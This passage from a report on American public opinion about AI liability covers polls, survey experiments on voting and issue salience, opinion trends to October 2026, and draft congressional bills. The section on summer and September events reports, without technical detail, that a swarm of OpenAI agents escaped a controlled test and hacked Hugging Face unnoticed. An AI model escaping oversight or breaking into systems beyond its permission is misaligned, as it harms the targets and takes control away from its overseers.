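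Support was also lower for penalties over a teenager's suicide than for liability for harm to children in general, even though suicide is among the gravest such harms. The word "major" may have put some people off. Others may have wanted compensation for the family, which a fine paid to the government would not provide. The 70% figure is therefore an imperfect guide to support for a bill like the AI LEAD Act, which would let families sue.

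Voters were as willing to penalise companies in the terrorist and power plant cases as in the case of a teenager's death. The first two resemble the catastrophes in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Support for penalties in all three cases tended to be higher in the Republican states than nationally. If legislators pass laws that protect only children, it is probably not because voters want companies to escape responsibility for other harms.

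Most people also wanted chatbots to meet professional standards when they advise adults. In The Argument's 2025 poll, where 79% favoured liability for harmful chatbot advice, 75% would hold chatbots that give medical advice to the same legal standards as doctors, and 73% would hold those that give financial advice to the standards of licensed advisers. Answers varied little by race, sex, income, education or presidential vote, though older people were more likely to say companies should "definitely" be liable.

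Holding chatbots to a doctor's standard could help Scott Winters, the Florida man suing OpenAI. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have told someone with his symptoms to stay in a recliner, rather than what precautions a reasonable software company should take. The standard could also make chatbots less useful. The Argument, which supports liability, points out that chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to an emergency room, and that a company liable for any medical advice would try to stop its chatbot from giving any. People who want chatbots to meet a doctor's standard may not want them to refuse medical questions.

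### A candidate with a position on AI

Toscano and Stone asked respondents to consider a candidate for Congress in their own district. Chance determined whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican, and which of three positions the candidate held:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children;
- limiting state regulation of AI;
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres.

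Each person saw one of the six combinations and said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The net effect is the share who said "more likely" minus the share who said "less likely".

Supporting liability for harm to children had a positive net effect for candidates nationally and in all six states, among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters. Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic candidates who took this position, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who did. Democratic voters opposed candidates who took either of the other positions, limiting state regulation or speeding up permits, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral on both.

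Voters were neutral on average about state regulation, but Republicans were divided. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, voters of both parties were less likely to support Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation. In the states where he had done worst, Republican voters favoured such candidates. This could matter in primaries, since a Republican in a safe seat is at greater risk from a Republican challenger than from a Democrat. However, the survey asked about the general election, and the researchers grouped the states this way only after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Patterns that researchers look for after seeing the data are more likely to be due to chance, so the result needs confirming in a new sample.

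Randomisation makes the six groups alike on average in their politics, age and feelings about AI. If people respond better to a candidate who supports liability than to one who supports preemption, the difference in position is the cause, apart from sampling error. Party loyalty does not bias the comparison, because a committed Republican who would say "more likely" about any Republican candidate raises the scores of all three Republican versions equally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that liability for harm to children is a more popular position for a candidate than preemption.

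It is much weaker evidence about how many votes the position would win. Every group learned something about the candidate's views on AI, so the researchers had no baseline for measuring a change in the vote. Respondents also judged only one candidate, so nobody had to choose between a Democrat who agreed with them about AI and a Republican who agreed with them about taxes and immigration. Toscano and Stone conclude that Trump voters in Republican states would switch votes over AI, but their design cannot show this. They do advise taking people's reports of how their votes would shift "with a grain of salt".

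### Why stated vote shifts are too large

In 2017 a pollster asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) doubt that the allegations won Moore support, and think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. Psychologists call this response substitution, which means answering the question one would like to answer instead of the one asked.

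To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock randomly selected some respondents to state their current opinion before saying whether new information had changed it. These people exaggerated the change much less. Barari et al. (2025), who studied reactions to Trump's indictments, describe the usual error as supporters saying they have become more supportive and opponents saying they have become more opposed.

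Questions about candidates' positions are the most common use of this format, accounting for 68 of the nearly 200 "more or less likely" questions that Graham and Coppock found in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In the AI experiment, a person who favours liability can answer "more likely" to show support for the policy, even if they would never vote for the candidate's party. Unlike party loyalty, this error does not cancel out when the two positions are compared, because more people favour liability than preemption. The gap between the positions then reflects how popular each policy is as well as how many votes it would change.

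The exaggeration could be very large. Suppose 1,000 voters learn that a candidate supports liability. If 500 say this makes them more likely to vote for the candidate and 100 say less likely, the net effect is 40 points. But if nine tenths of each group had already decided on the candidate for other reasons, the candidate could gain only 50 votes and lose only 10, so the real effect would be at most four points. That would still decide a close race, but few congressional races are close.

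Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their opinion is now, and then what it would have been without a given piece of information. In late 2019, they asked 4,034 Americans about the revelations that led to Trump's first impeachment in this way, and 72% reported no change in their support for impeaching him. The average change was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. People can be wrong about what they would have thought, so a randomised experiment is better still. For AI liability, researchers could describe two opposing candidates, randomly vary whether one of them supports it, and compare how many people choose that candidate in each case.

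### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

A position can only win votes from people who care enough about the issue to act on it, and in early 2026 AI was a low priority for the public. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a December poll in which 1,146 adults named, in their own words, up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Immigration came first with 44%, and 71% named at least one economic problem. AI was not among the ten most common answers. Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) reports similar results from a monthly telephone poll about the country's most important problem. Less than 1% of adults named the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, from January to March, and 1% did in April.

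People are more likely to choose AI as an important issue if a survey lists it as an option. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 6% of 3,008 registered voters put it among their top two issues.

| Pollster and date | How respondents answered | Result for AI |
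|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Up to five problems, in their own words | Not in the top ten |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Choices between issues on a list | 29th of 39 |
| Gallup, April 2026 | Most important problem, in their own words | 1%, for computers and technology generally |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% |

In the AP-NORC poll, 14% named unemployment or jobs, and a few of them could have been worried about automation without mentioning AI by name. A low average rank also doesn't rule out a committed minority. AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion on Blue Rose's list, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, and each of those issues has long decided some people's votes. But those issues have had organisations, voting records and clear differences between the parties for decades,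 while AI liability had little of this in early 2026.

Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The firm also tests advertisements for Democratic candidates. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accuses it of selectively emphasising alarming results. ITIF especially objects to a test advertisement that predicted AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. The criticism does not undermine the finding that AI ranks low, since that result works against the firm's argument that AI matters to voters. The rapid rise warrants more caution because it supports that argument and does not appear in Gallup's figures, although a category that starts below 1% could double without a noticeable change.

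Fear of AI did not make people much more likely to treat it as a voting issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% of all voters thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these figures rough, but the gap was clearly small.

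Congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In April, 6% of the senior staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator advised by such staff had little reason to fear losing a seat over a liability bill, whatever voters told the Institute for Family Studies. November's election and exit poll would be a better test than any of these surveys.

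Priorities can change quickly, however. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. That became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make voters care as much about AI.

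### What happens when a politician talks about AI

Politicians might also make voters care by campaigning on the subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a survey experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which the research institute RF Berlin published in March. They surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. A random group of 3,304 read nothing, while the others read one of three statements about automation and AI from an invented politician.

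The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether the respondent would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

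Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect, cutting the number of willing signers by about 7% to 8%. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest of the three to what a supporter of AI liability would say, persuaded more people that politicians should act but did not make people more willing to sign. A campaign could likewise raise support for regulation in the polls without increasing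 the number of people prepared to do anything about it.

All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so the pessimistic one did not lead people to back a distinct set of policies. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups.

In the experiment, almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org, or roughly one in fourteen of those who said they would. Part of this gap is due to the design, because the polling company did not let the researchers provide the link until the end of the survey. Voting is different, since someone who is already at the polls can change their vote without extra effort. Still, the gap is a reason to be suspicious of promises to vote on AI liability too.

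These results may not carry over to liability. The statements were about jobs, not injuries, deaths or lawsuits. The survey also predates the Raine case and the debate in Congress over preemption. Each person read at most one statement, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear politicians attack each other's positions. The results on jobs are consistent with earlier work by Borwein and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite. It found that candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring.

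### The dispute over making AI a bigger issue

If voters want liability but do not vote on it, supporters could try to make them care more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The researchers work for organisations that want stronger protection against AI risks, including extinction. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests decide it, and that the technology industry is much better organised than its critics. Campaigns on civil rights, climate change and guns have put neglected issues on the political agenda before.

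Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction are the wrong way to get people to act, because people avoid thinking about death and have never experienced anything like extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about extinction came last. Results varied least among the messages about children, which suggests that their subject mattered more than their phrasing.

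This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether even the best one would get many people to act. There is reason to doubt that messages about jobs would, because people in the researchers' own focus groups cared a great deal about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, in the RF Berlin experiment, a gloomy message about jobs did not increase willingness to sign petitions. The case for talking about children is stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in late August 2025, which is at least evidence of real behaviour.

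The choice of subject also affects what kind of liability law supporters could ask for. Courts already recognise a parent's claim over a child's death, but a worker who loses a job to automation normally has no claim against the company that made the software, however careless it was. Voters may not care about the distinction. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be "held financially responsible" for the American jobs it eliminates. Harris voters were more likely to agree than Trump voters, by 64% to 46%. A campaign about jobs might therefore raise the profile of AI but make liability more partisan and shift attention to taxes and benefits, which liability law does not provide.

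Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that politicians who take up a popular issue fit it to the causes they already have. He expects this to happen whenever an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue. Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, came to support a pause in AI development, and Josh Hawley, a longtime critic of large technology companies, became a critic of AI developers. Leicht argues that the success of such proposals then depends more on the economy and the public mood than on whether they would work. In his view, advocates who draw public attention to AI gain political influence but lose control over the policies that result.

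Leicht accepts that public attention is useful for blocking proposals. The groups that defeated the preemption proposals in 2025 ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree on what they opposed, whereas passing a law would require them to agree on its contents. He therefore recommends that advocates settle policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, quietly and early, through compromise between experts, industry and legislators. For issues that will become prominent anyway, he thinks advocates should have workable proposals ready before politicians look for them.

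Leicht says he is troubled by the objection that this keeps the public out of decisions that affect it. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge what they did. This is a reasonable defence of delay, but it works only if voters can see the compromise clearly enough to judge it. People who rarely think about AI are unlikely to notice which clause a committee removed from a liability bill.

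A more practical objection is that companies have no reason to compromise while the public is not watching. *The Public Doesn't Care About Your Tech Policy, And That's A Problem* (Stone, 2024) draws on conversations with nearly 100 politicians in several countries. Most agreed that AI needed more transparency and accountability, but they often hesitated to act without clear signs of public pressure. The history of SB 1047 supports Stone's argument, since Newsom vetoed the bill even after its supporters made concessions to the industry.

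Leicht replies that companies should compromise because, if they block every moderate proposal, advocates will turn to populists who may eventually impose much harsher rules. He also thinks supporters of regulation now have enough money and influence in Washington to negotiate, unlike the small groups that once took on the tobacco industry. This will work only if companies believe that voters will soon care about AI. In the spring of 2026, the rapid rise in Blue Rose's ranking could worry them, but they could also decide to wait because of Gallup's 1%.

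Liability may also suffer less from political attention than the safety rules Leicht has in mind. A rule that specifies which tests a developer must run can become useless if legislators get the details wrong. A law that lets injured people sue a careless company can leave much of the detail to judges and juries, who decide what reasonable care required. Supporters could campaign on the right to sue without asking voters to understand the rest. They would find it harder to campaign on the provisions that determine what a company pays, such as a cap on damages, a defence for companies that follow an approved standard, or the division of fault between a developer and a user. Industry lobbyists would also have the most reason to change those provisions.

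## How far concern hardened: repeated polls up to October 2026

In early 2026 few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, but many disliked it, and growing dislike could eventually change their priorities. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that worded the question differently. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive, and in the Pew and Gallup surveys only 9% were positive. It is harder to tell whether opinion had become more hostile, because a change of wording can affect the answers more than a year of events does. The best evidence comes from questions that a pollster repeats in the same words at different dates.

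### Questions asked more than once

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest series, on whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a joint project with Bentley University, covers whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and repeated the question in September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Napolitan News Service (2025) cover registered voters only. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on two rounds of interviews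 with mostly the same people, about four months apart.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Readings | Latest sample and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | Nov 2021: 37%; Dec 2022: 38%; Aug 2023: 52%; Aug 2024: 51%; June 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% | 3,488 adults, ±1.8 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% | Not in the release |
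| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Apr 2025: 44%; Mar 2026: 55%; Sept 2026: 53% | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | Aug 2026: 36%; Sept 2026: 39% | 1,277 adults, ±3 |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | Late 2023: 56%; Dec 2025: 63% | 1,001 voters, ±3 |
| Napolitan News Service | AI programs like ChatGPT are bad for America | June 2023: 34%; July 2025: 28%; Dec 2025: 40% | 1,000 voters, ±3.1 |
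| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Feb–Mar 2026: 42%; June–July 2026: 39% | 1,320 adults, ±3.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar 2026: 65%; June–July 2026: 68% | 1,320 adults, ±3.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Apr 2025: 69%; Mar 2026: 74% | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 |
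| Quinnipiac University Poll | The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | Apr 2025: 37%; Mar 2026: 47% | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 2025: 31%; 2026: 27% | Not in the release |

Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the strictly comparable series begins in December 2022. The table leaves out AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, which provides only one reading for each AI question.

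### What rose and what did not

On Pew's question, nearly all the increase in concern, 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, even as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Raines sued OpenAI and Congress fought over preemption.

Gallup and Napolitan both found that hostility to AI fell between 2023 and 2025, then rose again. The rise looks sharp when measured from 2025, but compared with 2023, Gallup's figures show no change and Napolitan's show a moderate increase. Sampling error does not explain the rise since 2025, because Gallup's eight-point increase would exceed the margin of error even if each poll had covered only 500 people.

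Quinnipiac first asked its question in April 2025, when hostility may have been unusually low, so part of the 11-point rise by March 2026 could also be a rebound. Many people who had no opinion in 2025 seem to have formed a negative one, since the share who gave no answer fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Pew's results could have stayed flat over the same period because it asked a different question. Someone already more concerned than excited in 2025 could have come to expect more harm than good by 2026 without changing their answer to Pew.

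The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, although the figure for all adults was almost the same in both years. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by roughly five points on average. Pew Research Center found a similar trend among young adults, as the title of its *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) indicates.

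The evidence that young people's worry makes them want rules is less clear. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 69% of those under 30 considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Annenberg found no such gap, with 74% of its youngest group and 70% of its oldest thinking the government had done too little.

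Worry about jobs rose in every series that measured it. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, from 73% to 79% in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026, and from 64% to 71% in Pew's between 2024 and 2026. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area also grew quickly, from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

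Neither worry leads naturally to AI liability laws. Workers normally cannot sue over jobs lost to automation, and people who oppose local data centres mostly object to electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Children's safety is much closer to the subject of the chatbot lawsuits. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, but Annenberg asked this only once, so we cannot tell whether that worry was growing.

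Demand for regulation was already high and rose only a little. Annenberg's increase from 65% to 68% was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured the change in each person's own answer, which is more precise because it removes differences between the two samples. This gave a rise of 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). If the public behaves like a thermostat, as Wlezien argues, demand should stay steady while people's preferences hold and the government does little.

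These answers were probably not guesses. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers about AI's expected impact in the first and second surveys, nearly as high as the correlation for how often they used AI (0.66). If most people had answered at random, the correlation would have been near zero.

### Three points in a month

The Reuters/Ipsos reading of 39% in September was the highest since the question began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so a three-point rise from August might look just large enough to count. But the August figure has sampling error as well. If two independent polls have margins of error $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin for the difference between them is

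$$m_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

Reuters/Ipsos polls vary in size. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505 adults between July 29 and August 3, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and 1,271 adults in a May poll, with a margin of 2.8 (Ipsos, 2026). The margin for the change is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.4$ points if the August reading came from a poll as large as the first, and $\sqrt{3^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 4.1$ points if it came from one the size of the second. A three-point rise is within sampling error in both cases.

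Opinion may still have shifted. With a margin of error of 3.4 points, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 6.4, so an increase is more likely than a decrease. There was also plenty of room for movement, since only 11% saw a positive effect and half of the respondents were unsure or did not answer.

Quinnipiac's polls are a better test of whether worry grew over the summer, because they are further apart in time and both sample sizes are known. The March poll covered 1,397 adults and the September poll 1,202, so the margin of error for the change is $\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.8$ points. The share expecting more harm than good fell from 55% to 53%. Given the margin, the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three, so a large increase is unlikely. Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's community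 did rise by more than the margin, from 65% to 72%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Weighting can also make a poll's margin of error wider than its sample size alone would imply. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 people in May, which would have given a margin of about 2.2 points if each person had counted equally. CBS gave some people more weight than others to match the population, which raised the margin to 2.7 points. That margin still leaves out other errors, such as those that arise when people who join a survey panel differ from those who don't.

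Belief that AI could endanger humankind changed even less than general worry. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that it could, about the same as in August 2025. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. The wording may have differed, and the 2023 poll covered all adults, so the two figures can't establish a three-year trend, but they make it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe was new in 2026.

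### Trust in the companies

There seems to be no repeated national question about trust in AI companies specifically. Gallup's question is about businesses that use AI, which could include a bank or a hospital as well as OpenAI. Trust in these businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 but remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell further, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

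Quinnipiac's question about who leads AI development relates more directly to the companies, although it measures whether people feel represented by those leaders rather than whether they trust them. The share who felt unrepresented rose by ten points in a year, while the share who said they did not know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. Only 5% felt represented in each year. As with expected harm, much of the change was from having no opinion to having a negative one.

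In September 2026, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the June 2023 Ipsos poll, 83% distrusted AI developers, but the two pollsters asked about different things, so the lower figure in 2026 is not evidence that trust had improved.

Many people who suspected the companies' motives also credited them with good intentions. In the CBS survey, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. A legislator proposing a liability law could therefore appeal to suspicion of the companies' motives without having to persuade voters that AI was useless.

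### What people wanted done

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In 2026 polling, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. Annenberg found similar figures by party, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans who thought the government had done too little.

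In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This is stronger evidence than most because the question included a drawback. The requirement resembles a statutory duty of care, but Quinnipiac did not specify who would write the standards or whether an injured person could sue a company that ignored them.

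In Fox's May poll, 80% of voters wanted regulation to prioritize protecting the public interest, while 19% preferred promoting innovation. But slightly more voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing the issue (54%) than said the same of the federal government (51%). In the CBS survey that month, 67% doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

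By September, majorities also wanted development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

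In AP-NORC's October poll, 64% of adults similarly said AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans agreed on those two aims but agreed less on pace, with about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

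### The summer and September events

In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test, and neither company had noticed at first. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, fearing that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the development of its most advanced models, and other major companies called for a slowdown too. On September 29 Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, instead of new federal rules.

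Much of the public's alarm that autumn predated these events. Quinnipiac had recorded its 11-point rise in expected harm by March, and Pew interviewed people in June. The events could have affected the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on September 20, but the rise it recorded may be due to chance. Quinnipiac interviewed people a few days later and found them no more likely than in March to expect harm in daily life.

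Even if the three-point rise were real, these polls could not show whether any one event caused it. By mid-September, respondents could have heard about the hack, the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown, and Reuters/Ipsos did not poll between these events. The midterm campaign and rising electricity prices were also in the news. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the effect of those calls, since people who follow AI news probably already held different views.

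The calls for a slowdown could also have changed what people supported without making them more afraid, because once company leaders were asking for it, a voter could favour slowing down without siding against the industry. Even after the agent incident, 52% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. To measure the effect of a single event, researchers would need to remind a random group of respondents about it, or happen to interview the same people shortly before and after.

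### More worried people, or people who care more

More people can become worried about AI without the issue becoming more important to those who were already worried. If 400 of 1,000 voters are worried about AI and 5% of them would let it decide their vote, AI decides 20 votes. If another 100 voters become worried and the share stays at 5%, AI decides 25 votes. If the number of worried voters instead stays at 400 but the share doubles to 10%, AI decides 40.

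Most of the series in the table measure only how many people hold a view. Fox's question comes closer to measuring how strongly they hold it, because it counts only those who are extremely or very worried. That share rose by seven points in two years, more than the margin of error of about four points between two polls of this size. Some of those voters may have been only mildly worried in 2023. Strong feelings are much more common among AI's critics than among its admirers. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

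People can feel strongly about AI and still care more about other issues. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about, although half thought it was moving too fast, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. Such a group would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible. In July, voters wanted congressional candidates to talk about the economy far more than any other topic, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026).

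Claims Journal nevertheless described AI as a key issue in the midterms, with many candidates in both parties running against its expansion, largely because of data centres and fears about jobs. An issue can rank low nationally and still matter a great deal in a district where people strongly oppose a particular data centre. But voters who did put AI first had no obvious party to reward, since few Americans in AP-NORC's October poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

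## 2026: Congress drafts liability and duty-of-care bills

The AI LEAD Act did not reach a vote in 2025, but members of Congress drafted several more proposals in 2026 on AI safety and who should be responsible for the harm AI causes. Many include what their sponsors or the press called a duty of care, though these duties have little in common.

Two examples help show the differences. Scott Winters was using ChatGPT himself when it gave him the advice he blames for his embolism. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the emergency room shuts down, and a patient who had never used AI dies.

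### Blackburn's draft

On March 18, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft is nearly 300 pages long, and its name is an acronym for a longer title that promises to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

Its first title would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would write rules on minimum safeguards and enforce them with state attorneys general. An attorney general could win damages on behalf of residents, but an injured user could not sue under this title.

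Another title reproduces the AI LEAD Act, which covers every kind of AI system and would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers for negligence or under strict liability.

Someone in Winters's position would benefit from both titles, since officials could enforce the chatbot rules and he could bring his own case. The hospital patient's family could use only the liability title, because the chatbot duty protects only users. The liability title defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so it could help people the European Union's product liability rules don't cover, such as someone who has only lost money.

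The draft is unclear about how a developer and a deployer would split damages if both contributed to an injury. Each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full award from either company, but the rest of the phrase limits each company to its own share. A court would have to choose between the two readings, and if the deployer were bankrupt, the victim could gain or lose most of the award depending on that choice.

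Despite its name, the draft would leave many state rules in place. Its liability title overrides state law only where the two conflict. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a general clause also preserves common law and other generally applicable law, and warns companies not to abandon their state compliance programmes. The draft would also greatly increase the industry's liability, partly by repealing Section 230 after two years, and would fine developers of advanced systems at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part in federal evaluations.

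### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, these companies would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents within 15 days and hire licensed outside organisations to check their work. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

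Federal and state attorneys general would enforce these duties. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft gave injured people no new right to sue but preserved existing remedies, including product liability claims. Winters could therefore have continued his case under existing law. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them.

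The override drew most of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that leading House Democrats on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to the audits.

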